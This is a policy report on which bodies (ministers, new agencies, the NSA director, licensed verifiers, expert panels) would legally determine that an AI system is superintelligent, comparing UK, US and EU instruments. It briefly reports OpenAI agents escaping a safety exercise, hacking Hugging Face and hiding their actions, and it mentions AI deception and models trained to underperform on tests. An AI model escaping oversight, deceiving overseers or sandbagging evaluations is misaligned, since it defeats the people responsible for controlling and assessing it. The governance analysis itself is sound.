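# Delegating the determination that an AI system is superintelligent to agencies or expert panels

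## What it means to let a body decide that an AI is superintelligent

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive domains. In 2026 legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills to ban it. Such a ban requires someone to decide whether a particular system falls under it. In this report, a determination is an official finding that an AI system has crossed a legal threshold, with legal consequences. The deciding body is the minister, agency, expert panel or international secretariat with the power to make that finding. No enacted law appears to provide for a formal finding of superintelligence, so any description of how one would work must rely on proposals and the practice of regulators in other fields.

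A ban can easily omit who decides whether its conditions are met. A March draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a call by AI pioneers and technology leaders for a prohibition that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely. The quoted call does not specify who would declare that this consensus had been reached.

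### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). At that rate, the leading companies may have passed a threshold by the time a law takes effect, even if it looked distant when the legislature started drafting.

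Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* recounts that more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the press release that announced the US bill, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A company that slow to notice its own agents' actions is poorly placed to be the only judge of their capabilities.

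The bills followed in September, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on the 8th, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on the 23rd. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the British government will not back Sobel's bill, and Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out that bills from individual members very rarely become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the American bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bills are relevant here because they set out different ways for a legal system to recognise a superintelligence.

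### Three ways to fix the threshold

A legislature can write a definition into the statute and leave the courts to apply it. The UK bill mainly takes this approach. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, as drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Intentionally deploying or operating such a system would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Prosecutors could bring a charge without a minister first declaring the system superintelligent, and a criminal court would decide whether the system met the definition.

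This approach is attractive because elected legislators define superintelligence in public and a judge with no stake in the industry applies the definition. But the court would rule only after someone had allegedly built or run such a system, and a jury would have to decide whether the software could have defeated the British state. The drafters partly addressed the delay by also making it a crime to work towards such a system, intentionally or recklessly.

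Legislators also disagree on what the definition should be. In the US, Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill they introduced three weeks later covered systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system that equals human experts in many fields but surpasses them in few would meet the first definition and probably not the second. Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In the UK, Sobel has also argued for an amendment covering systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*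 describes this as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a UK minister, had told the House of Lords in January that both the definition and whether superintelligence is achievable at all were still matters of debate (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

A numerical threshold avoids that argument. The usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the US bill, the temporary pause on advanced AI would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Aguirre (2025) argued in Chapter 8 of the online essay *Keep the Future Human* that regulators can count and audit compute with little ambiguity once they have good rules for doing so, and that the hardware is scarce and expensive enough to track. A developer can also calculate the figure before training begins. But compute is only a rough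 guide to ability, because two models trained with the same amount can differ a great deal in what they can do, and better training methods get more out of each operation. This may be why Sanders and Casar used a compute threshold for the pause and a description of abilities for the permanent ban.

The remaining option is to give the decision to a named body. The statute states a purpose and perhaps a loose description, and officials decide which systems it covers. An early example is S. 2938, introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI within the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy a covered system without meeting the bill's requirements for developers, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Sanders-Casar bill combines all three devices: a statutory definition, a compute figure and a new Department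 of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need a charter from the department once the pause ended.

Aguirre argued that developments a government means to prohibit need definitions that are as precise as possible, while powerful AI that it means only to manage will be full of grey areas and needs strong institutions. Superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the bills would prohibit it outright but nobody has a precise definition of it. The drafters therefore turn to an institution to decide what qualifies.

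### One system, from suspicion to review

Suppose a developer has trained Model K and uses it internally but has not released it. What would have to happen before the law could stop K?

Someone must open a case. The developer might report K because its training compute passed a set threshold. An employee might complain, or an incident might alert the authorities. Under a licensing system, the case would have opened earlier, when the developer applied for permission to train.

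To gather evidence, the deciding body then needs to test K and see the company's own results and its records of what K has done in internal use. Outsiders do not normally have this access. Amodei has proposed that companies give outside evaluators standing access much like an employee's, and has committed Anthropic to doing so.

The officials must then make the finding. Suppose they test K in twenty fields and it beats human specialists in eleven, five of them branches of mathematics. Whether that counts as "most domains" depends on how they drew up the list. If they had counted mathematics as one field, K would have won in only seven of sixteen. They must also decide which humans to compare K with, and how sure they need to be when a test gives an unclear result. Their decision is therefore partly a technical finding about what K can do and partly a reading of the statute.

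After a finding that a system is superintelligent, somebody still has to issue the halt decision, which is the order that stops development, internal use or release. They also have to choose how far the order goes. The company might have to stop training K further but keep running it for existing work, or shut it down altogether. The early US summary describes the most extreme version, in which a federal agency supervises the destruction of any superintelligence.

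Finally the developer asks for a review, either by a court or by the deciding body itself on new evidence. If K was an ordinary model, the order has destroyed a large investment and withheld a useful product. The body could also make the opposite mistake and clear K when it is dangerous. In that case there may be nobody to bring an appeal, since the company is content and the public has never heard of K.

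### Rules and single cases, advice and orders

A body can exercise its power by making a general rule for future cases, such as that any model passing a certain set of tests counts as superintelligent, or by deciding that one particular model does. The UK draft gives the same minister both sorts of power. The minister may add to the list of "precursor skills", abilities taken as signs that superintelligence is near, by making regulations that Parliament must approve. The minister may also designate an individual supplier of computing power for closer monitoring, but must give that supplier notice with reasons. The procedures differ because a rule affects many people who will not take part in the decision, so it calls for publicity and a political check, whereas a single decision falls on one company, which will want to see the evidence and answer it.

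Rules let developers know in advance what will count as superintelligent, but a developer can also train a model to stay just under the threshold. Case-by-case decisions are harder to game but harder to predict. A sensible statute would probably combine published criteria with some discretion to designate a system that the criteria missed.

The other distinction is between an advisory body, which reports its view to whoever decides, and a binding body, whose decision takes effect in law. Under the US bill, a board of experts gives scientific and technical advice, while a department makes the rules and approves public deployment, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described. Labels can obscure this distinction. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory pre-release evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),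 the US Commerce Department body that evaluates such models. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research organisation, Khan (2026) judged that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". The developer must submit to the test and publish the findings with its response, but may then release the model anyway.

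Khan thought this would work for most of the framework, because bad publicity and later liability both give a company reason to listen. For catastrophic risks, she called it the weakest point in the design, since a lawsuit afterward does not undo the harm. That objection applies fully to superintelligence. Anthropic's rival plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests, an approach modeled on aviation safety.

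### The case for delegating and the case against

Expertise is the usual reason to hand such a decision to a specialist body. Few legislators or judges can tell whether a test of an AI's abilities was sound. OpenAI's blueprint adds that the federal government has resources no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Khan accepted this but noted that the government lacks access to the models, the newest evaluation methods, and the people who know how to use them. The argument from expertise is therefore partly an argument for creating a body that does not yet exist.

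The second reason is speed. A legislature may take years to amend a definition, while a regulator can revise its tests as models change. The third is distance from electoral pressure. A finding that Model K is superintelligent would anger a large company and its investors, and might seem to help a foreign rival. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. An official who answers directly to a president with that view would find it hard to declare that an American company had built superintelligence and must stop. Delegation alone does not remove this pressure, because a cabinet department also answers to the president. Independence has to come from the legal rules for appointing and protecting the people who decide.

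The first objection to delegation is that it weakens accountability. Voters can remove a legislator who bans a useful technology or lets a dangerous one through, but they cannot remove a panel of computer scientists. The usual remedies are reporting duties and court review. These help, but a legislator or judge who could not have determined whether a system is superintelligent may also struggle to tell whether the panel was wrong.

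Discretion is the harder problem. OpenAI's blueprint calls for "adaptive" institutions that update their standards as they learn. Khan observed that an adaptive institution is also a discretionary one, and that a body which keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party before it. In this field that party will nearly always be the developer. She pointed to the usual American remedy, the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires an agency that wants to change a binding rule to publish the proposal, take comments and give reasons. Those steps take time, and speed was one of the reasons for delegating. A regulator that took four years to define superintelligence would be no quicker than a legislature, and delays that long do happen. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan noted that four years later there was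 still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

Developers complain of uncertainty. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, objected that the US bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research. On that reading, the bill would outlaw systems already in use, and its criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

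The criticism is fair, but it applies to wording that Congress itself would enact, so keeping the definition in the statute does not prevent vagueness. A deciding body could make the problem worse by changing its mind from case to case, or reduce it by publishing the tests it uses. If the law allowed, the body could also tell a developer before training starts whether the planned successor to Model K would fall under the ban, whereas a criminal court decides only after someone has been charged.

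## Who would decide: ministers, agencies, intelligence services and private panels

Drafters have assigned decisions of this sort to at least five kinds of decider: a minister, a new government department, the head of an intelligence agency, licensed private inspectors, and a panel of experts set up under a contract. Only the minister and the department appear in bills that would ban superintelligence. The others appear in instruments with different aims, but these also require someone to certify that an AI system has crossed a threshold or failed a standard.

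### The Home Secretary

Under ControlAI's May 2026 draft of the UK bill, a criminal court would apply the definition of superintelligence, but the Home Secretary could widen the crime. The draft makes it a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, to facilitate the development of a superintelligence. This includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill. The Home Secretary keeps the list of precursor skills, and adding a skill to it makes more activities criminal.

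Clause 5 requires the Home Secretary to list four abilities: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into doing serious harm, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary may add others with Parliament's approval. That approval is a real check, though Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them.

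The Home Secretary has a similar power to add "accelerants", meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, the automation of AI research. Pursuing an accelerant is a crime whether or not a superintelligence results, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The drafters evidently meant Parliament to vote on additions here too, but because of a numbering error, the subsection requiring the vote refers to itself instead of to the power to add. Read literally, the May text would let the Home Secretary create a new offence punishable by up to life imprisonment under the weaker default procedure, in which regulations stand unless Parliament objects, which it very rarely does.

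That weaker procedure also applies to regulations under clause 13. In these, the Home Secretary must prescribe precautions, such as filtering certain material out of training data, that developers have to take to avoid improving precursor skills. The regulations may also set out tests and scores that count as evidence of a material improvement, although a court could still find that evidence unconvincing.

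Suppose prosecutors charged the developer of Model K with recklessly facilitating superintelligence. They would point to K's score on the minister's hacking test and to a precaution the developer skipped. Under clause 8, skipping it is enough to establish recklessness if the omission is connected with the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary. The jury would still reach the verdict, but the minister would have chosen the test, the threshold score and the precaution. The precursor list plays no part in the separate offence of deploying or operating a superintelligence, so the court would have to apply the statutory definition itself in those cases.

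The minister could also stop K without a trial or a finding that K is a superintelligence. A suspension notice under clause 26 requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that carrying on would create a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. An emergency direction under clause 29 doesn't require even a suspected breach. The Home Secretary need only reasonably believe that a precursor skill in K has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary to deal with that risk. The direction can run for up to six months, and the minister can renew it.

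This decision would probably matter most, because it would come first. A criminal trial might begin a year or more after K first alarmed anyone, and no sensible government would leave K running until then. As a result, the careful definition in clause 3, which the sponsors present as central to the bill, might seldom come before a court. The draft does constrain the Home Secretary, who must state the evidence behind an emergency direction and consider whether a milder measure would be adequate.

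No clause obliges the Home Secretary to consult anyone. Before making the precaution regulations, the minister must give Parliament a written assessment of the threats and of how each precaution would reduce them, and must review it at least every six months. The minister must also have regard to the best available scientific and technical evidence. The minister must therefore give reasons, but civil servants could fulfil these duties without speaking to an outside scientist or the developer. Clause 31 lets the Home Secretary designate a public authority to exercise the enforcement powers, which could be a technical body with staff able to test K. The minister would remain responsible and could still use the powers directly. The Home Office would still list skills and set precautions, because Clause 31 does not cover those decisions.

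British statutes usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, so any of them can act. This draft specifies the Home Secretary, who oversees the police and the domestic intelligence service, MI5. The choice fits a definition based on threats to the armed forces, the intelligence services and the police. It also means that a minister responsible for security would judge research in universities and companies, as well as the government's own AI projects, because the draft binds the Crown.

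ControlAI wrote the bill with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published a version on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The definition Out-Law quoted from the introduced bill matches the May wording except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The introduced bill also restricts precursors and creates new criminal offences. The clause numbers here are from the May draft, and the September bill may differ in the detail of the minister's powers.

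More than 70 MPs and peers, including fifteen former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Figueiredo says the government is instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Those measures would also require someone to decide which systems pose such a risk, and a minister is again the obvious candidate.

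### A new department with a board of experts

Sanders and Casar would give the work to a new department. Stan reported that the full text of their bill is now public, along with a summary of each section. Besides defining superintelligence and setting the compute figure, the bill bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

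In the UK draft the minister can add to the list of warning signs. Here Congress would write the list, but someone would still have to decide what terms such as deception mean. Out-Law mentioned recent disclosures by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, including one in which an AI tool used deceptive practices to reach its objective. If a single lie in a test were enough, the ban might cover every advanced model. A rule that required a settled tendency to deceive would leave the department to decide how often, and in what conditions, a model must lie to meet that standard.

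The department would have several chances to stop Model K. The company would have to obtain its charter, submit its plans before developing K, and get final approval before releasing it. Officials could refuse at each point without declaring K a superintelligence. They might prefer to do so, since rejecting an application over a weak safety case is much easier to defend than announcing that a company has built a machine more capable than people.

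The early summary by Sanders and Casar gives the agency the tasks of enforcing the prohibition, monitoring the most capable systems throughout their lives for dangerous capabilities, and supervising both the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It does not name an official who must first conclude that a system is superintelligent. Presumably the head of the agency would decide, since the agency cannot supervise the destruction of a superintelligence without having identified it. But the bill also carries prison terms of up to 20 years, and in a criminal case federal prosecutors would bring the charge and a jury would ordinarily have to agree that the system met the definition. The jury could disagree with the agency, and a developer might win the agency's approval for a system and then face a prosecutor who thought it was illegal all along, unless the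 law made that approval a defence.

The early definition covered both systems that already match or exceed human abilities and systems that "can easily be modified" to do so. Whoever applied it would have to judge K as it is and also predict what a competent engineer could turn it into with modest effort. Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about this prediction.

The US bill goes further than the UK draft on consultation because it includes a board of experts, whose advice the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called independent. The early summary does not specify who would appoint the members, whether the department must consult them before it rules on a system, or whether it must explain why it rejects their advice. The department would find it awkward to ignore the experts if it had to publish the board's opinion on K with its own reasons for agreeing or disagreeing,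 but it would be free to decide as it liked if consultation were private or optional.

The decision-makers in the two bills would also start with different resources. The Home Secretary already has a department, security-cleared staff and access to the intelligence services, but little reputation for expertise in machine learning. The American department would have to recruit all its staff, competing with the companies it regulated, and advanced development would have to wait until it was ready. Over time, though, it could become the more expert of the two.

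### The director of the National Security Agency

Casar told reporters that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, Roll Call reported. The Trump administration's approach is voluntary and gives the key judgement to a spy agency.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the only instrument discussed in this section that is in force as public law. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models (broadly, their skill at attacking and defending computer systems), not superintelligence. Developers choose whether to take part in the review, and the order provides that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

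The order concerns the label "covered frontier model". It instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of measuring cyber capabilities within 60 days, and to set the level at which a model should receive the label. The director of the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War.

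It is not entirely clear what the director determines. The sentence that gives the director this power immediately follows one about setting the threshold, so the power may cover only the general rule. A later paragraph lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model qualifies, without naming an official. The director may well both set the rule and apply it to particular models, but a statute with heavier consequences would need to be clearer, so that a developer knew whom to argue with about each decision.

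The Commerce Department has a role in designing the measurement process through the head of its standards institute, which houses CAISI. But the department is not among those the director must consult about the determination, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in which models receive the label.

The benchmark is secret, and there are decent reasons for that. A published test of hacking ability could show foreign governments which weaknesses the NSA considers serious and what it can measure. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to stay just under the threshold or to do badly on the test's specific tasks.

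But they can't plan around it either. Under the order, the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that K qualifies without learning why. Independent scientists can't check whether the tests measure what the NSA thinks they measure. If the director raised the threshold under pressure from a company or the White House, the public wouldn't know. The handful of officials with clearances who could object all serve the same president.

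The NSA's own interests are another worry. It exploits weaknesses in foreign computer systems as well as repairing American ones, so a model that is very good at finding such weaknesses is both a danger and a useful tool. The agency may judge the danger accurately because it knows the subject so well, but it also has a reason to want early access to the model. The order provides for up to 30 days of access before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners.

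The secrecy is easier to accept because the label has so few consequences. A covered model goes through a short voluntary review, and its developer works with the government to choose partners who will get it early. The order also directs agencies to make covered models available, where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for their own defence, so the label is partly a way of getting a powerful tool to people who need it. A finding of superintelligence, by contrast, could lead to the destruction of the model and prison for its makers. It would be very hard to justify punishing people for exceeding a threshold that the government had refused to disclose to them.

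As a compromise, a superintelligence law could make public which abilities count and what level is required but keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do. The UK draft takes a similar approach. The Home Secretary would set the thresholds in public regulations, and inspectors could withhold the content of their tests from the developer.

### Licensed private verifiers and attorneys general

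The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to check AI developers. Attorneys general can go to court. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up its implementation, as Cappelletti reported.

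This arrangement divides the power that the UK draft gives to one minister. Whoever grants the licences decides which verifiers are competent, and the verifier examines Model K. If the result is bad and the company carries on anyway, an attorney general can ask a judge to intervene, and the judge decides what happens. This process could stop K for failing a safety standard without anyone ruling on whether K is superintelligent.

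Private verifiers are attractive for their expertise, because they can specialise and pay closer to industry salaries than a ministry can. Several verifiers could also try different tests, where a single government department might settle on one set and defend it for years. If one verifier missed a dangerous ability in K, a competitor might catch it.

If the developer chooses its own verifier, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one, and the licensing authority has to prevent this by withdrawing licences. At the court stage, an attorney general is a lawyer with a small technical staff at best, and would have to rely heavily on the verifier's report. If the verifier had cleared K, evidence for a lawsuit would probably come only from an accident or a whistleblower.

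For a ban on superintelligence, private verifiers look better suited to gathering evidence than to deciding whether a system is superintelligent. A legislature can reasonably ask a licensed firm how an AI system performed in twenty fields, but a government would need a strong reason to let a private company interpret the statute.

### The panel in the OpenAI-Microsoft contract

A commercial contract is the closest anyone has come to setting up a panel to rule on a general level of machine intelligence. For years the dealings between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, depended on artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Roll Call described AGI as theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning, a step below superintelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

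Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached it. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring that it had reached AGI. In December 2024 the technology news outlet The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check a profit figure, but it measures commercial success, and a company could make that much from software that nobody would call generally intelligent.

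Under new terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, which reduced what was at stake in the panel's decision.

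The announcement did not disclose the panel's criteria, its members or who would appoint them, and it mentioned no deadline or appeal. The panel's announced role was to check a claim by OpenAI. If OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet about it, nothing in the announcement gave the experts a way to raise the matter themselves. A public body with the same limitation would be of little use against a developer that had strong reasons to stay silent.

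The contract had one advantage that a ban would lack. OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, and both could afford excellent lawyers and scientists. A panel can do good work when two well-informed opponents each try to expose the flaws in the other's case. In a hearing on whether Model K is superintelligent, the developer would argue that it isn't, and nobody with the same knowledge of K would argue that it is, so the deciding body would have to supply that opposition itself.

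The expert panel is not known to have ruled on anything. In April 2026 the companies amended the contract again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of its technological progress. The panel lost its main purpose because an AGI declaration would no longer stop the payments. The companies seem to have found it easier to agree on a date and a sum of money than on what AGI is. Legislators who want to ban superintelligence can't use a date in the same way, because it has no bearing on whether K is dangerous.

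### The five instruments side by side

| Instrument | What the text fixes | Who fills the gap | Consultation or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (May 2026 draft) | Definition of superintelligence; first four precursor skills; criminal offences | The Home Secretary, by regulations, notices and directions; a criminal court at trial | No duty to consult experts; Parliament votes on new precursor skills and receives a written assessment of the precautions |
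| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US, September 2026) | Definition of superintelligence; compute figure for the pause; precursor characteristics | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, through rules, charters and approvals; the early summary names no official to make the finding | An expert board advises the department |
| Executive Order 14409 (US, June 2026) | A voluntary review of cyber capability; no authority for compulsory licensing; does not address superintelligence | The NSA director, using a classified benchmark | The director must consult named officials, all inside the executive branch |
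| Great American AI Act (US draft) | A role for licensed private verifiers | The verifiers, then attorneys general and judges | A court hears any case that an attorney general brings |
| OpenAI-Microsoft contract (October 2025 terms) | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | An independent expert panel; the announcement gave no criteria or members | None disclosed; the companies ended the link between AGI and payments in April 2026 |

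## How a case begins: licensing before development or designation by the regulator

A law can bring Model K before one of these deciders in two ways. Pre-market licensing forbids an activity until the regulator approves it, so the developer has to open the case, and K stays off if it doesn't. Under designation, developers may carry on until the regulator places a system or a company in a restricted class, so K keeps running unless the regulator notices it and justifies interfering.

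### How licensing works

Drug approval in the United States is a familiar model. A company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials. The FDA can put the trials on hold if they look too dangerous. Otherwise the company runs them at its own expense, normally in three phases, and then applies for permission to sell the drug. FDA scientists review the data and either approve the drug for particular uses or refuse and list the deficiencies.

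Under licensing, a company must produce evidence to get a decision. That would be a considerable advantage with AI, because developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. But they would have reasons to present the evidence favorably, or to describe a new model as a small change to an approved one. Boeing had its 737 MAX certified as a variant of a 1960s design, which spared it the full review of a new aircraft. Because developers update their models constantly, a licensing law for AI would have to define when an update counts as a new model.

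Licensing creates a lot of work for the regulator because it must examine every applicant, including the harmless ones. The Federal Aviation Administration handled its workload by letting Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the flight-control software involved. An AI regulator short of specialists would also be tempted to let developers' employees do its checking.

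Licensing also gives officials more reason to fear wrongly approving K than wrongly refusing it. They will be blamed if they approve K and it causes a disaster, whereas a wrongful refusal loses the developer money and denies the public a product it never saw. Critics of the FDA have long argued that the same imbalance makes its officials too cautious, because patients who die waiting for a drug rarely make the news. Caution is easier to defend for a system that people may be unable to switch off, but licensing delays every model above the threshold, most of which will be ordinary.

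### S. 5616 and its review office

In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which came close to a licensing scheme for AI. The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA (2024), an archive of AI laws and proposals, but it set out the procedure in more detail than most.

It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an official appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The office would have overseen models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Sanders-Casar bill. To be covered, a model also had to be accessible to users in the United States and either broadly capable or designed for work in fields such as biology or hacking.

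The office would first write a standard evaluation of how much easier a model makes it to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The developer would run the evaluation itself, send in the results and give notice that it wanted to deploy. The under secretary in charge could then open a review, ask for more material and score the results against standard rubrics. The review would assess whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs of those five kinds. If not, the under secretary could prohibit deployment, with an explanation. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

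This was closer to a veto than a licence, because the developer had to test K and give notice but didn't need approval. The under secretary could decline to open a review, and no provision expressly required the developer to hold K back during one.

The bill also barred the office from requiring this evaluation for any other risk. An under secretary who concluded that K outperformed people in every field could not have prohibited K for that reason. Evidence that K deceived its developers would have mattered only if it related to one of the five listed threats. A superintelligence law could use the same procedure but would need a different test.

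### Training, internal use or release

S. 5616 defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". While building K, the developer would have had to follow the bill's standards for security and red-teaming (testing in which people try to make a model misbehave). But it could then have used K internally for as long as it liked, and the under secretary could not have forbidden it. Read literally, the bill might not have covered an unreleased K, because a covered model had to be accessible to users in the United States.

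A licence tied to release makes more sense for drugs, since a drug harms nobody until someone takes it. Even so, drug developers need permission before the first human trial, and a prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it flies. In both fields, the developer needs permission before anyone could get hurt. With superintelligence, people may be at risk while the system is still in the laboratory. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face got out of a safety exercise, and no release licence would have applied to them. Thieves could also steal an internal model, and the developer could use the model to design its successor. K's developer might have used K to build a stronger system before applying to release K.

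Requiring the licence before the training run would be early enough, but K's abilities would not exist yet. The regulator could judge only the amount of compute, the developer's security and the results from smaller models. Its decision would rest on a forecast of K's abilities, and engineers can add to a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem.

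The main decision is probably best made at the internal-use stage, because by then there is a model to test. But testing a model is also a way of using it. The law would have to allow tests in isolation and forbid other work, and an outsider could struggle to tell the two apart. A cautious statute would therefore require permission twice, first before training, based on limited evidence, and again before K did any real work, based on test results. The Sanders-Casar bill puts its checks before development and before release, so the treatment of internal use would depend heavily on the new department's rules.

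### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Union has the most developed designation procedure for AI now in force. It covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class well short of superintelligence. Developers of these models have extra duties to test them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, but may still build and sell them.

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, so in most cases nobody has to make an individual finding.

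Article 52 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Companies allocate compute well before a large training run, according to *Recital 112*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text. The Commission could therefore hear about K before K exists. Designation thus provides some of the early warning that a licence would, without making the developer wait for permission.

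With its notification, the developer may argue that K poses no systemic risk despite its compute, for example because it used most of the compute on a narrow scientific task. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, K stays in the class. The presumption saves officials a great deal of work because they need to study closely only the developers that object.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, for instance when a developer has failed to report it or has reached similar abilities with less compute. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

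- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values in a model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on tests of ability, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

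The annex assigns no weights to these criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion. The two criteria about users would not help the Commission assess an unreleased K, which has no users. A finding of superintelligence would have to rest mainly on the test results.

A panel of independent scientists may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. The Commission has recruited 60 experts, and an alert needs a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. On a full panel, that means 31 votes. The alert lets the Commission open an assessment, using its powers to demand information and test models, and the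 Commission then decides whether to classify the model as posing systemic risk.

Reason to suspect is a suitably low standard for an alert, but it is strange to require 31 scientists to agree before sending one. If five members who understood a new danger could send an alert, the Commission would waste some time on false alarms. That seems minor compared with missing a superintelligence, since an alert binds nobody.

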